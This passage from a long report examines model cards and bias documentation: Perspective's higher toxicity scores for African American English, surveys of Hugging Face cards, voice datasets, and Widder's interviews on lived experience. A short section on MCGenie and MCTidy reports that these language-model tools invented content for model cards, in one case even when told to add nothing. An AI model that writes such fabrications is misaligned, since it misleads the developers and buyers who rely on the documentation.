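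A developer could have broken these results down by dialect and still missed the problem by choosing the wrong measure. The program that Sap and colleagues trained on Davidson's tweets was 94.3% accurate on African American English and 87.5% accurate on white-aligned English. This is presumably because the workers had labelled most of the dialect tweets offensive, so a program that did the same for nearly all of them would usually be right. A model card that gave only accuracy would have made the program seem to work better for the dialect's speakers.

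The researchers had trained these programs themselves. In December 2018, a month before Mitchell and colleagues presented their cards, Sap and colleagues also collected scores from Perspective. The correlation between dialect and toxicity score was 0.31 on Davidson's tweets and 0.45 on Founta's, but only 0.06 on 100,000 random tweets and 0.04 on a sample of tweets by people who had stated their race. All four correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.06 explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. The penalty probably falls mostly on tweets with strong language, which are common in the first two collections, and not on everything a speaker of the dialect writes.

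### Whose opinion the labels record

Perspective learned from crowd workers' labels, and what a worker calls toxic depends partly on what the worker knows. Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. Asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), workers averaged 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with either kind. A short explanation was enough to change the labels, though some workers may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted, because the extra instructions also said that certain words are harmless in the dialect.

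Raters' beliefs make a difference too. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and another 173 to rate 571 posts. In the larger set of posts, conservative raters found African American English more offensive than liberal raters did. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black posts as racist, and Perspective's scores for those posts matched their ratings somewhat better than other raters' (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.17). That difference narrowly misses statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of the study a pilot.

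They had expected white raters to find the dialect more offensive than Black raters did, but the 15-post study found no significant difference. The labellers of the Waseem collection were sympathetic experts, feminist and anti-racism activists, but the program that Davidson and colleagues trained on it still flagged tweets in the dialect as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets. So hiring different labellers would not necessarily have solved the problem.

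### The gap five years later

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective and five other programs on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two collections of interviews. They typed out a dictionary of more than 1,800 African American English expressions and counted how many each text contained. Spelling alone could raise a score. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24.

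The highest-scoring fifth of tweets started at 0.25 among those with none of the listed expressions and at around 0.55 among those with at least one. Tweets, reviews and interviews with more of the expressions tended to get higher Perspective scores, even after Resende and colleagues controlled for swearing, grammar and subject matter. In the tweets, swearing had nearly four times as large an effect as the expressions did.

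However, the dictionary is a crude way to recognise a dialect. In the interviews, Black speakers and white speakers from Ohio both used about one listed expression per sentence, so the list must include a good deal of ordinary English. The result for tweets is more convincing because the researchers had separate dialect labels, which were also associated with higher toxicity scores.

### Why the card could not show the gap

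Dialect was not among the card's factors, so none of its charts could show a difference between dialects. An overall average can hide such a difference. In an invented example, a program checks 10,000 harmless comments, 9,000 in mainstream English and 1,000 in African American English. It wrongly flags 450 of the mainstream comments (5%) and 200 of those in African American English (20%). The overall false positive rate is 650 in 10,000, or 6.5%.

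A newspaper choosing a moderation tool might well accept a rate of 6.5% without knowing that speakers of the dialect wrote 10% of the comments but received 31% of the wrong flags. A breakdown by identity term would not reveal this disparity unless one of the terms were much more common in the dialect.

Mitchell and colleagues did not present the card as complete, and their caveats describe the artificial sentences as "not comprehensive". In the paper, they concede that a card depends on its writer's honesty, and they suggest that a developer might use the ethical considerations section to record testing with a specific community. The main studies of toxicity and dialect came out after the paper, so it would be unfair to blame them for not citing those results.

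"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for cards to list foreseeable factors, and dialect was foreseeable. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that common language identification software was more likely to mistake African American English for something other than English. Testing Perspective on the dialect would have been laborious, since sentence templates were unsuitable and there were few trustworthy labels, but the card could have listed dialect as relevant but untested in one line, as the smile detector's card did for skin type. The phrase "not comprehensive" applies to every test, so readers can't act on it. If the card had said "not tested on African American English", a newspaper with many Black readers would have known to run a trial first.

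### What speakers of the dialect could have added, and what outsiders found

A speaker of the dialect who tried Perspective for ten minutes might well have typed something like "I saw his ass yesterday" and been surprised by the score. The most valuable contribution such a person could have made to the card was a missing entry under "relevant factors". Speakers could also have written test sentences and explained which words are insults and which are not. If the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues is a guide, their help would have mattered less for labelling. However, the study's raters were Black and white Americans, and a Black rater does not necessarily use the dialect.

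None of this happened, but Sap and colleagues found the gap anyway, and they needed only access to the service and some tweets. Outside testing worked well for the limited aim of discovering that a program treats a dialect badly. It also has an advantage over any model card, because the testers had no reason to protect the product.

It also had drawbacks. By the time the results came out, Perspective had been scoring comments for about two years. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had not documented who the labellers were or what instructions they followed, so the outsiders could measure the gap but not explain it. The testers also relied on knowledge from the dialect's speakers that had already been written down. Sap and colleagues took their example phrases from a linguist's 1998 study of how African Americans use supposedly obscene words, and Resende and colleagues took theirs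 from a dictionary of Black speech. If a community's language has no such record, an outside tester would have to start by asking its members.

### After Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision partly to lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, credit Jigsaw with publishing model cards and its own bias tests. They add that Perspective's failures are so well known partly because its closed competitors have published nothing comparable.

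The review also shows that a model card has little control over how a model is updated or used. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with each release, but Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing lists of changes. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of text prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The card's intended uses were helping moderators and giving feedback to writers, but in 29 of the papers, researchers used Perspective to filter training text for language models. Perspective flags African American English too often, so this filtering removes more of the dialect than of other English, and the resulting models understand the dialect less well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a related problem at a later stage of training, where the programs that grade a model's answers often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

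Many platforms are now replacing tools like Perspective with language models that follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four such moderation systems, from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it as an insult. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

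Some of these systems report only whether a post is unsafe, so Chance and Chang had to count every such flag as a judgement that the slur was an insult, which may make those systems look worse than they are. Still, their study combines testers from outside the company with judgements from people who use the words, both of which Perspective's card lacked.

A developer can also run HateCheck, a public test set from 2021 that includes both hateful and harmless sentences containing the same slur. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the four systems in the original study classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses of slurs correctly, and that the two commercial services did worst. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

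Slurs are only a small part of a dialect, though. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines how six openly available language models continue a text written in African American English. The models tended to switch to standard American English, and the strongest trigger was a grammatical feature, the double negative in phrases such as "ain't nobody". The models were not moderating text, but if a moderation system has a similar weakness, neither HateCheck's slur sentences nor Chance and Chang's 300 posts would isolate it, because they test the meaning of slurs and not the grammar of the rest of the sentence.

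## What published cards say about bias

Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, left dialect out of the card they wrote for Perspective. Most cards have less expert authors and are on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models and datasets. Anyone can upload a model there with a description file, which the site labels "Model Card". The site offers guidance on what to write but does not check the contents.

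### Counts from Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and these models accounted for about nine in ten downloads. The researchers used software to detect the usual sections and found that 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, where a warning about bias would normally go. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards had a limitations section.

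A limitations section can be about something other than bias, such as the longest text a model accepts. About 30% of these sections, or roughly one in twenty of all cards, mentioned shortcomings of the training data, including bias and gaps in coverage. Authors who reported test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set rather than separate figures for each group. Liang and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be broken down by sex, race and age.

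Datasets on Hugging Face can have cards too. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 7,433 had a card with any content, and another 6,578 had an empty one. Hugging Face suggests five sections for a card, one of which, "Considerations for Using the Data", is for describing the dataset's social impact, biases and other limitations.

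Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. In the cards for those 100 datasets, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text, while the sections describing the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. A third of all the dataset cards had a section on how to use the data, which the template did not ask for.

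Length is a crude measure. Yang and colleagues quote one author who reported that women made up less than half of the speakers in most of the languages, which is information a developer can act on. Another author warned that "the social biases of the time" might appear in the dataset, but that warning applies to almost any collection of old texts.

Both counts are now several years old, and Hugging Face has grown to nearly three million models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent count. It used a program to produce AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of what a model consists of and where it came from, for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The program extracted an entry on limitations for 16.7% of the models and one on safety risks for 9.8%, though it probably missed some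 warnings written in ordinary prose.

Smaller studies give much higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of 100 model cards covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a keyword search of 18 cards of popular models, which found something on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents by hand: 102 model cards from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, and 30 model descriptions not labelled as model cards.

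| Study | Documents | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 model cards, 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 2022 | A limitations section | 39% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 model cards and similar descriptions | Any discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |
| Bhat and colleagues | The same 132 | Measurements to support that discussion | Under 10% |
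| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 model cards | Anything on bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A limitations entry that software could extract | 16.7% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 cards of popular models | Intended use, limitations, risk or misuse | 67% |

The samples and definitions differ too much for the table to show a trend. The most comparable figures are 17.4% in 2022 and 16.7% in 2026. The 2026 sample left out little-used models, which should have raised its share, but the two programs also searched in different ways. There is still no sign that limitations sections have become common.

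### Vague warnings and missing measurements

The drop from 35% to under 10% in Bhat and colleagues' figures shows that many authors who mention bias have no measurements of it to report. In one card, Salesforce says it tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model", but leaving out this data does not show that the model is fair. Perspective receives only the text of a comment and still gives African American English higher toxicity scores. Without demographic data, the developer may also be unable to compare groups to check for bias.

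Other card authors refer the reader to an older model. Liang and colleagues quote a card whose author warns that the model "may have the same biases" as BERT, the language model it was built on. The warning is probably right, but the reader still doesn't know what those biases are.

Developers can be exact about a model's limits when they have looked for them. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a program that finds people in images, warns that it may fail on anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on people who are more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting. A warning about dialect or skin type could be just as specific if somebody had tested for those differences.

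In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation formats and several studies and cards, then checked which of these requirements ten model cards met. All ten cards had information on the quality of the data, training or evaluation. Descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy were scarce, although "factors" is one of the model card's original headings. The researchers conclude that developers stress capability and reliability and overlook fairness, among other things.

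The sample of ten cards is small, but it should have been better than average, since five came from a list of cards that earlier studies had praised. Puhlfürß and colleagues partly blame the original template, in which "ethical considerations" is a vague heading near the end.

### Voice datasets

Developers of speech recognition particularly need to know whose voices a dataset contains. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) examined the websites, papers and data files accompanying nine voice datasets and interviewed 13 people who work with such data.

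All nine datasets came with a summary, and the makers of eight stated what the data was for, but they wrote far less about the speakers. Eight datasets came with information on the speakers' gender, but only two on accent, one on nationality and one on age. None had information on education, dialect or language background, such as whether a person grew up speaking the language or learned it later. One dataset contains a single speaker, so a breakdown would be pointless. For the others, a developer cannot tell from the documents whether second-language speakers are included.

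One interviewee had worked with a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and realising that every voice was North American. The makers had chosen the voices because they were North American and had said so, but in their academic paper, which the interviewee had not read closely.

Another interviewee, who created datasets, was unsure how to record dialect. The team could label each recording or ask the speakers which dialect they thought they were speaking. These methods record different information, because a labeller may hear an accent that the speaker would not name, or may never have heard of the variety the speaker identifies with.

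Reid and Williams also describe a team that copied the structure of a well-known speech dataset without much thought, because it was the usual example. If the older dataset has no field for accent, the new dataset and its documentation won't have one either.

### Reports from the laboratories

The large AI laboratories have staff to run tests and write them up, so lack of time is a poor excuse. Their system cards are long, but much of the space goes to dangers other than bias. OpenAI's card for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, describes more convincing deepfakes as the new safety challenge. Where laboratories report on bias, as Anthropic does, the tests mostly concern what a model writes about people and politics, which is a separate matter from how well it works for different groups of users.

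A model with a single task is easier to test by demographic group. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has a section headed "Demographic performance". Technology companies, investigators and charities use such classifiers to find images not previously identified, while they can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints.

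*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses test results in which the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for a model card, and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the article. The card shows the failure in numbers, for a named group, so a platform can see it before relying on the classifier. The platform could then send more images to human reviewers, for example, although this would also flag more harmless pictures.

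OpenAI could make the comparison because the test images had tags for estimated age, race and sex. A US charity, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, had given the company controlled access to data from past cases. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the figures alone cannot show whether skin tone causes the misses.

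Other makers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better or worse. Rodriguez and colleagues say that companies fear criticism and legal liability. That fear can lead a company to keep quiet about a gap it knows of, so a thin bias section is not always a result of laziness or ignorance. A company that does publish bad results may also lose careless buyers to a competitor that has published none.

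### Cards that a language model writes

Software might write model cards when authors don't, and it already writes some sections on environmental impact. Only 2% of the model cards that Liang and colleagues counted had such a section, but model-building tools had apparently written about 85% of those sections. The tools could do this because they track a model's carbon emissions during training. They can't produce a comparable figure for bias unless somebody first supplies test data labelled by group.

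*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes a more ambitious program called MCGenie. It gives a language model the files that come with a model, including any research paper, and asks it to write a card under Mitchell and colleagues' headings. The researchers tried it on 48 Hugging Face models, chosen because they already had long, detailed cards written by people.

A jury of other language models then checked each section against the files it cited. They judged 26 of the 48 cards fully correct, and the rest typically had one faulty section. Most of the errors were misreadings of a source, such as the wrong size for a dataset, but about 23% were inventions. MCGenie described one model as specialising in a particular language based only on the model's name.

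A card is "correct" in this test if it matches the files. If a developer never considered dialect, the files will contain nothing about it, and MCGenie can produce a correct card that also omits it. The scores for similarity between the generated and human-written cards have the same weakness. They averaged 0.9 out of 1, but some of the highest scores were for headings with little or nothing under them in either version.

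The section for intersectional results was empty in 44 of the 48 human-written cards, even though the researchers had chosen these cards for their detail. It was also empty in 41 of the generated cards. A program can copy such results from a paper only if someone has run the tests.

| Heading | Empty in human-written cards | Empty in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation factors | 27 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
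| Intersectional results | 44 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| Caveats | 3 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

MCGenie left "evaluation factors" empty less often than the human authors did, presumably because it found details in the research papers that they had not copied over. It did worse on caveats. These often come from an author's experience of where a model goes wrong, which the program cannot retrieve unless the author wrote it down elsewhere.

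A language model's training data may well include reports that toxicity classifiers tend to mishandle African American English, so the model could usefully suggest that a developer test for dialect. But a claim on a model card that a particular classifier mishandles the dialect would be a guess until somebody tested that classifier.

The same researchers built a second program, MCTidy, which only rearranges an existing card under standard headings. Although it was instructed to add nothing, they had to correct invented or misread content in about 10% of the subsections, mostly descriptive ones such as intended users and ethical considerations. These additions were usually vague and seldom plainly false. Human authors also write vague ethics sections, so a reader would have trouble telling an invented one from a real one.

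### Lack of effort or lack of knowledge

There is good evidence that many developers don't try to write full model cards. To see whether cards affect downloads, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research write cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. Over the next three weeks, downloads rose moderately compared with similar models that the researchers left alone. The original developers had therefore passed up a fairly quick way to attract users.

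Even description files that are called model cards rarely discuss bias. Bhat and colleagues found that only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in their sample discussed ethics or bias, even though the site offers training on how to write a card. The Hugging Face team had written at least four of the cards for the models' creators.

But effort can't be the whole explanation. The most popular dataset cards have every section filled in and still contain very little about bias. Liang and colleagues mention an internal Hugging Face study in which the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. This makes sense, because a developer can copy the training settings from a file. Describing who a model fails requires test data from those people, or at least some idea of who they are, and nobody can gather that in 40 minutes.

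If lack of effort were the main problem, reminders should largely solve it. Bhat and colleagues built DocML to try this. The tool adds a panel with the model card's headings to the notebook software in which data scientists write code. The panel explains each heading, links to good examples, and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

Bhat and colleagues gave 16 people an incomplete model card and asked them to improve it while working on the model. Eight of them had the DocML tool, but the researchers had told everyone about model cards beforehand. Three of the eight with the tool added something on ethics, and none of the other eight did. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The tasks took only about 20 minutes each, and the researchers acknowledge that a laboratory study cannot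 show how well such reminders work in an ordinary job.

Still, the result agrees with Boyd's, in which many engineers raised an ethical problem only after she asked about it. Prompting probably does get more people to write about bias, but what they write depends on the information they have. Two of the three participants noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, which anyone could see from the data. The third also listed sensitive inputs and considered how the model might affect two particular groups.

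These additions would help readers of the card. But the participants could not have learned from the panel how a wrong prediction would harm the people in the dataset. A better reminder would not have helped either, because the notebook did not contain that information.

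## Interviews with 75 technologists: how model cards can push lived experience aside

Some people in technology companies know from their own lives how a product fails. An engineer with dark skin who tests a camera program, for example, may notice a fault that her colleagues never encounter. David Gray Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that model cards can make her colleagues less willing to listen to her. Epistemic power is influence over what counts as knowledge. Widder thinks model cards and similar tools strengthen the authority of numbers. This gives AI ethics more standing in a company, but he warns that it may take standing away from lived experience "in equal and opposite measure".

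### Who took part

Widder interviewed 75 technologists remotely between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked for companies, from startups to multinationals, and many worked on open source projects. Several were academics, and a smaller group were activists who questioned the local development of technology for policing and prisons. Most lived in North America or Europe, and others in Asia or Africa. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary, and one declined to state a gender.

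He picked people from a range of settings and found more through their contacts. A typical interview lasted an hour, and he varied the questions to suit each person. Some participants wanted to talk about an ethical concern that they had already raised at work without result. Interviewing them is a good way to learn how a company dismisses a concern, but it can't show how often that happens. The paper doesn't say how many participants held each view.

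Widder often asked people which tasks they found exciting and which felt like a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a new system, which included ethics questionnaires and often a model card. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for a single product, and her team then gave her the job every time.

### The engineer who wanted one answer

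Another engineer was reviewing his organisation's model card template, and it bothered him that so much of a card is subjective. If he gave the same card, dataset and model to someone else, he said, "his answer might be different". His team was trying to automate much of the work with software that runs the model on the data and calculates figures for the card. He had not yet decided whether a person needed to answer the questions.

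Widder sees this as an attempt to give ethics the authority of engineering. He thinks the engineer expected a card to settle ethical questions, when it should prompt debate about them. Mitchell and colleagues did want model cards to standardise ethical reporting, but Widder acknowledges that they wanted to let people in different institutions ask questions, and that they presented the card as one tool among many.

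The engineer is right about part of the card. Two people who calculate a false positive rate from the same data should get the same number, and software will probably make fewer mistakes. But the sections on intended uses and ethical considerations call for judgement. Suppose one engineer writes that a face detector is suitable for shops, and another foresees guards stopping innocent customers. A buyer would want to know about that disagreement, but a program that fills in the section with a fairness score would leave it out.

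### Grey hands

In the other episode, a woman who worked on virtual reality was the only woman of colour on her team. The software showed users white hands in place of their own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to operate the program with one hand. A well-known virtual reality program already offered both, and her team was working with people these options could help.

She first cited papers on how diversity brings users back to an application, because she expected the company to respect that kind of evidence. When this didn't work, she told the team about her own reaction to seeing white hands where hers should be. She reasoned that if it troubled a developer, it might trouble users even more. She worried that colleagues would attribute her opinion to her being a woman of colour, and she held back because she didn't want to "rock the boat too much".

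The company added neither of the options she had requested, telling her that nobody had asked for them. Instead, it made the hands grey for everyone, which she disliked and called a "colorblind" outcome. The grey hands no longer favoured white users, but they matched nobody's skin colour and did not help people with one hand.

### The argument in four steps

Widder builds his case from interviews and theory together. Reduced to its main steps, it runs as follows:

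1. Technology companies treat ethics work as a chore, with lower status than building systems.
2. People who want colleagues to take ethics seriously therefore present it in terms that engineers respect, such as measurements, standard forms and automated tools.
3. As this succeeds, colleagues come to expect evidence about ethics to fit those forms.
4. Someone who reports a harm from her own experience then has less standing, because her evidence does not fit.

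If the argument is correct, better model cards could make the problem worse, because a card showing low error rates for every group would strengthen the impression that ethics consists of error rates.

### Situated knowledge

The suspicion of neutral-looking numbers goes back to the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who argues in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that everyone sees the world from a particular body and position in society, and through particular instruments. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick". In her view, an account is more objective when the people who made it say where they were looking from and can answer for it.

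Haraway rejects the idea that all opinions are equally good. She calls it another god trick, because a person who claims to see from everywhere equally doesn't have to answer for any particular view. She also denies that oppressed people are automatically right. Their standpoints need critical examination like anyone else's, but she prefers them because people in those positions are less likely to deny that all knowledge involves interpretation. On this account, the virtual reality developer was well placed to notice the hands, though she could be wrong about what other users want.

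Haraway accepts measurement. She wants reliable accounts of the real world, but objects to forcing people to translate everything into one standard language. A table of error rates is compatible with this view if the card records who chose the groups and why. It becomes what she calls a "god trick" when readers treat it as a complete account of whom the model harms.

### Epistemic oppression and testimonial injustice

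Haraway describes how people know things, and the philosopher Kristie Dotson asks what stops some of them from contributing what they know. In *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique* (2018), a French translation of an earlier English essay, Dotson defines epistemic oppression as a persistent exclusion that hinders a person's contribution to knowledge. She explains three forms of it by adapting Plato's story of prisoners who sit chained in a row in a cave and see only shadows on the wall in front of them. The model card examples in the table are invented.

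| What goes wrong | In the cave | With a model card | Least change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People apply shared standards unfairly | The others distrust prisoners on the left because of a prejudice | A team ignores a Black tester's report that it would have believed from a white tester | Apply the existing standards fairly |
| Shared concepts are insufficient | The common language has no word for shadows visible only from the left | The card's list of factors has no entry for dialect | Add new concepts |
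| The whole way of knowing is unsuitable | The prisoner at the far left has evidence that the cave is larger than the others believe, and they laugh | The team accepts only measurements, so an account of living with the product is not evidence | Recognise the limits of the system and perhaps transform it |

The last form is the hardest to correct, because people have to examine their way of knowing by using it. Dotson calls this stability resilience, the ability of a system to absorb a large disturbance without changing its structure. She adds that people need some of it, since nobody could learn anything if their whole picture of the world changed every day. The grey hands illustrate resilience, because the company absorbed the complaint by changing a colour but kept its rule about whose requests count.

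Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes a narrower wrong, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Dotson treats this as an example of shared standards unfairly applied. The virtual reality developer feared this kind of injustice when she worried that colleagues would see her view as a quirk of her identity. But the company could have rejected the same request from a white man for the reason it gave her, that nobody had asked. Teaching managers to be less prejudiced would not be enough, because a rule or a form can exclude knowledge even if everyone who applies it is unprejudiced.

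Dotson's essay isn't evidence that this happens in technology companies. She says she uses an allegory because she wants to define epistemic oppression, not to demonstrate that it exists. Rogers, in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, also rejects her view that some forms of epistemic oppression cannot be reduced to unequal social and political power. If Rogers is right, a more senior job might have helped the virtual reality developer more than a new theory of evidence.

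### Complaints that have to fit a procedure

Widder explains how complaints fail by drawing on Sara Ahmed's research on universities. Starting in 2017, Ahmed collected accounts from students and academics who had complained about problems such as harassment, bullying and inaccessible rooms. In *Complaint as Feminist Pedagogy* (2021), she reports that universities drop many complaints because the person did not submit the right forms in the right way at the right time. The struggles behind those complaints then go unrecorded.

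One of her interviewees was a neuroatypical lecturer returning from long sick leave, who needed more time to do her work. An occupational health doctor dictated a letter about her complaint to a computer that transcribed it. She objected to his wording and refused to sign. If she had kept quiet, the letter would have passed for a proper record of her complaint. People harmed by a model are in a weaker position when a developer describes that harm on a model card, because nobody asks them to sign it.

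Another academic, who uses a wheelchair, had to keep pointing out that her university was booking rooms she could not get into. Ahmed observes that the whole university's access problem became this woman's personal issue. The virtual reality developer feared something similar when she said that colleagues sometimes considered her "intense".

Widder acknowledges that a harassment complaint differs from a request for a product feature. It also matters for his argument that a university's complaints procedure is supposed to receive complaints, whereas a model card describes a model for people choosing one. A card can leave out a complaint without preventing anyone from making it elsewhere.

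### Do model cards cause the exclusion?

The best-supported part of Widder's argument is that ethics work has low status. Participants told him so directly, and it fits the thin ethics sections on many published model cards. But the release steps they complained about covered much more than ethics, so engineers may simply dislike paperwork.

There is also good evidence that numbers draw attention to bias. Widder himself calls the documentation of unequal performance crucial and powerful, and points out that a witness cited Gender Shades in testimony to the US Congress. That study complicates his argument, because Buolamwini's measurements grew out of her own experience with software that could not detect her face, and they brought that experience to the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored it. Widder could reply that this supports his point, since people listen to a researcher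 who can test three commercial products but not to a person who can only describe what happened to her.

The grey hands episode is much weaker evidence against model cards. It did not involve a model card, and the paper gives only the developer's side. She cited published research as well as her personal experience, and neither persuaded the company. If the company had been rejecting experience in favour of scholarly evidence, the research should have helped. The company cited a lack of demand, so the obstacle seems to have been commercial.

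Another team in the study, which was developing a body scanner for health, did take personal experience into account. Its members volunteered to be among the first people scanned. They knew that a scan could motivate some people and make others feel worse about their bodies, so they designed a tutorial that warned users they might be shocked. The participant who described this attributed the team's care partly to a shared passion for the customer. Companies may welcome experience only when it improves a product for paying customers. Widder accepts that epistemic power often comes from economic power. If companies do work this way, a better model card would have done little for the virtual reality developer.

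A man who made deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, is a clearer example of how asking for numbers can push a harm aside. It bothered him that public debate focused on faked politicians when most deepfakes are pornography made without the subject's consent. Yet he wanted an "objective" discussion, and he doubted that the pornography mattered much to it because no one knew how many users were making it and the quality was often poor. A woman who appears in one of these videos is harmed however many people make them. No model card was involved here either, but his demand for a count made her experience easier to set aside.

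Standard forms can also help people speak up. Widder cites research by Michael Madaio and others, who found that raising fairness concerns can feel risky for a person's career and that a checklist can make them easier to raise. An employee can say that the form requires an answer instead of presenting the concern as her own grievance. One of Ahmed's interviewees similarly used a procedure to press her university to investigate within its own deadline.

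Standard measures also let a buyer compare models. If the developers of two toxicity classifiers report false positive rates for the same dialect on the same test, a newspaper can choose the classifier with the lower rate, which it couldn't do from one user's account of one classifier. A critic can answer that the comparison covers only what both developers measured, and that a newspaper may stop asking questions because of the better score.

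Several sections of a model card are open text rather than numbers, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested using the one on ethical considerations to record testing with a particular community. The critic's best reply is that the developer decides what goes there, if anything. Affected people can't write in the section themselves, so it is of little use to them.

Interviews can't settle whether model cards make companies take lived experience less seriously, but an experiment might. Researchers could present managers with the same concern, either as a colleague's experience or as a measurement, and compare their responses in companies that have just adopted model cards and in similar companies that have not. Widder made no such comparison. He writes that cards "risk" this effect, which is a fair warning, but "equal and opposite" implies a trade-off of a definite size, which he did not measure.

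### What researchers choose to measure

There is better evidence in academic research than in Widder's episodes that people study what fits the available forms. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* examines 189 papers from four leading conferences and organisations. Of these, 155 gave no working definition of bias. Sixty-one of those gave examples instead, and the other 94 evaluated or defined bias purely mathematically, for instance as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of images.

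Gender bias appeared in 151 of the 189 papers, compared with 57 for race or ethnicity, 39 for age, 36 for religion and 25 for nationality. A common explanation was convenience, because large datasets with gender labels already exist. Of the papers on gender, 138 treated it as having only two values. In 114 of those, the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation but used the two categories because the data came that way.

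Exceptions included studies of caste, of people who stutter, and of lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German. The review probably missed others because it found papers by searching for words such as "bias". It overlooked a community-centred study of image generators in South Asia whose title did not contain the expected terms. Studies that begin with people's experience may be especially likely to use different words.

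The review covers research rather than documentation, so it doesn't show that model cards cause narrow thinking. It even recommends that bias researchers attach a one-page fact sheet, modelled on the model card, to their work and consult users who see biased output about their own identity. Together, these recommendations suggest that a standard form need not compete with experience if its writers have talked to the people concerned.

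Later work applies the same theories to other parts of AI. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies Fricker's ideas to AI design and argues that drawing on more sources of knowledge makes a system's output more accurate. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, addresses how rarely research about workers includes their voices. Timnit Gebru, who helped invent both datasheets and model cards, is a co-author.

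*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) moves in the direction Widder warns about. It turns several kinds of epistemic injustice into formal measures, including contributory injustice, Dotson's term for cases where dominant frameworks prevent marginalised people's own interpretations from being taken up. Some of these measures are based on the shortfall between an ideal state and the actual one. Formal measures might persuade an engineer who would not read an essay by Dotson. But if only engineers define the ideal state, the score could repeat the injustice it is meant to detect.

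### Humble technical practices

Widder proposes "humble technical practices", in which companies keep using numbers but the people who do technical work state openly what their methods cannot tell them. Researchers usually list technical flaws, such as a small sample, in a limitations section. Under Widder's proposal, they would also say which questions measurement cannot answer, and direct readers to people or work that can help with them.

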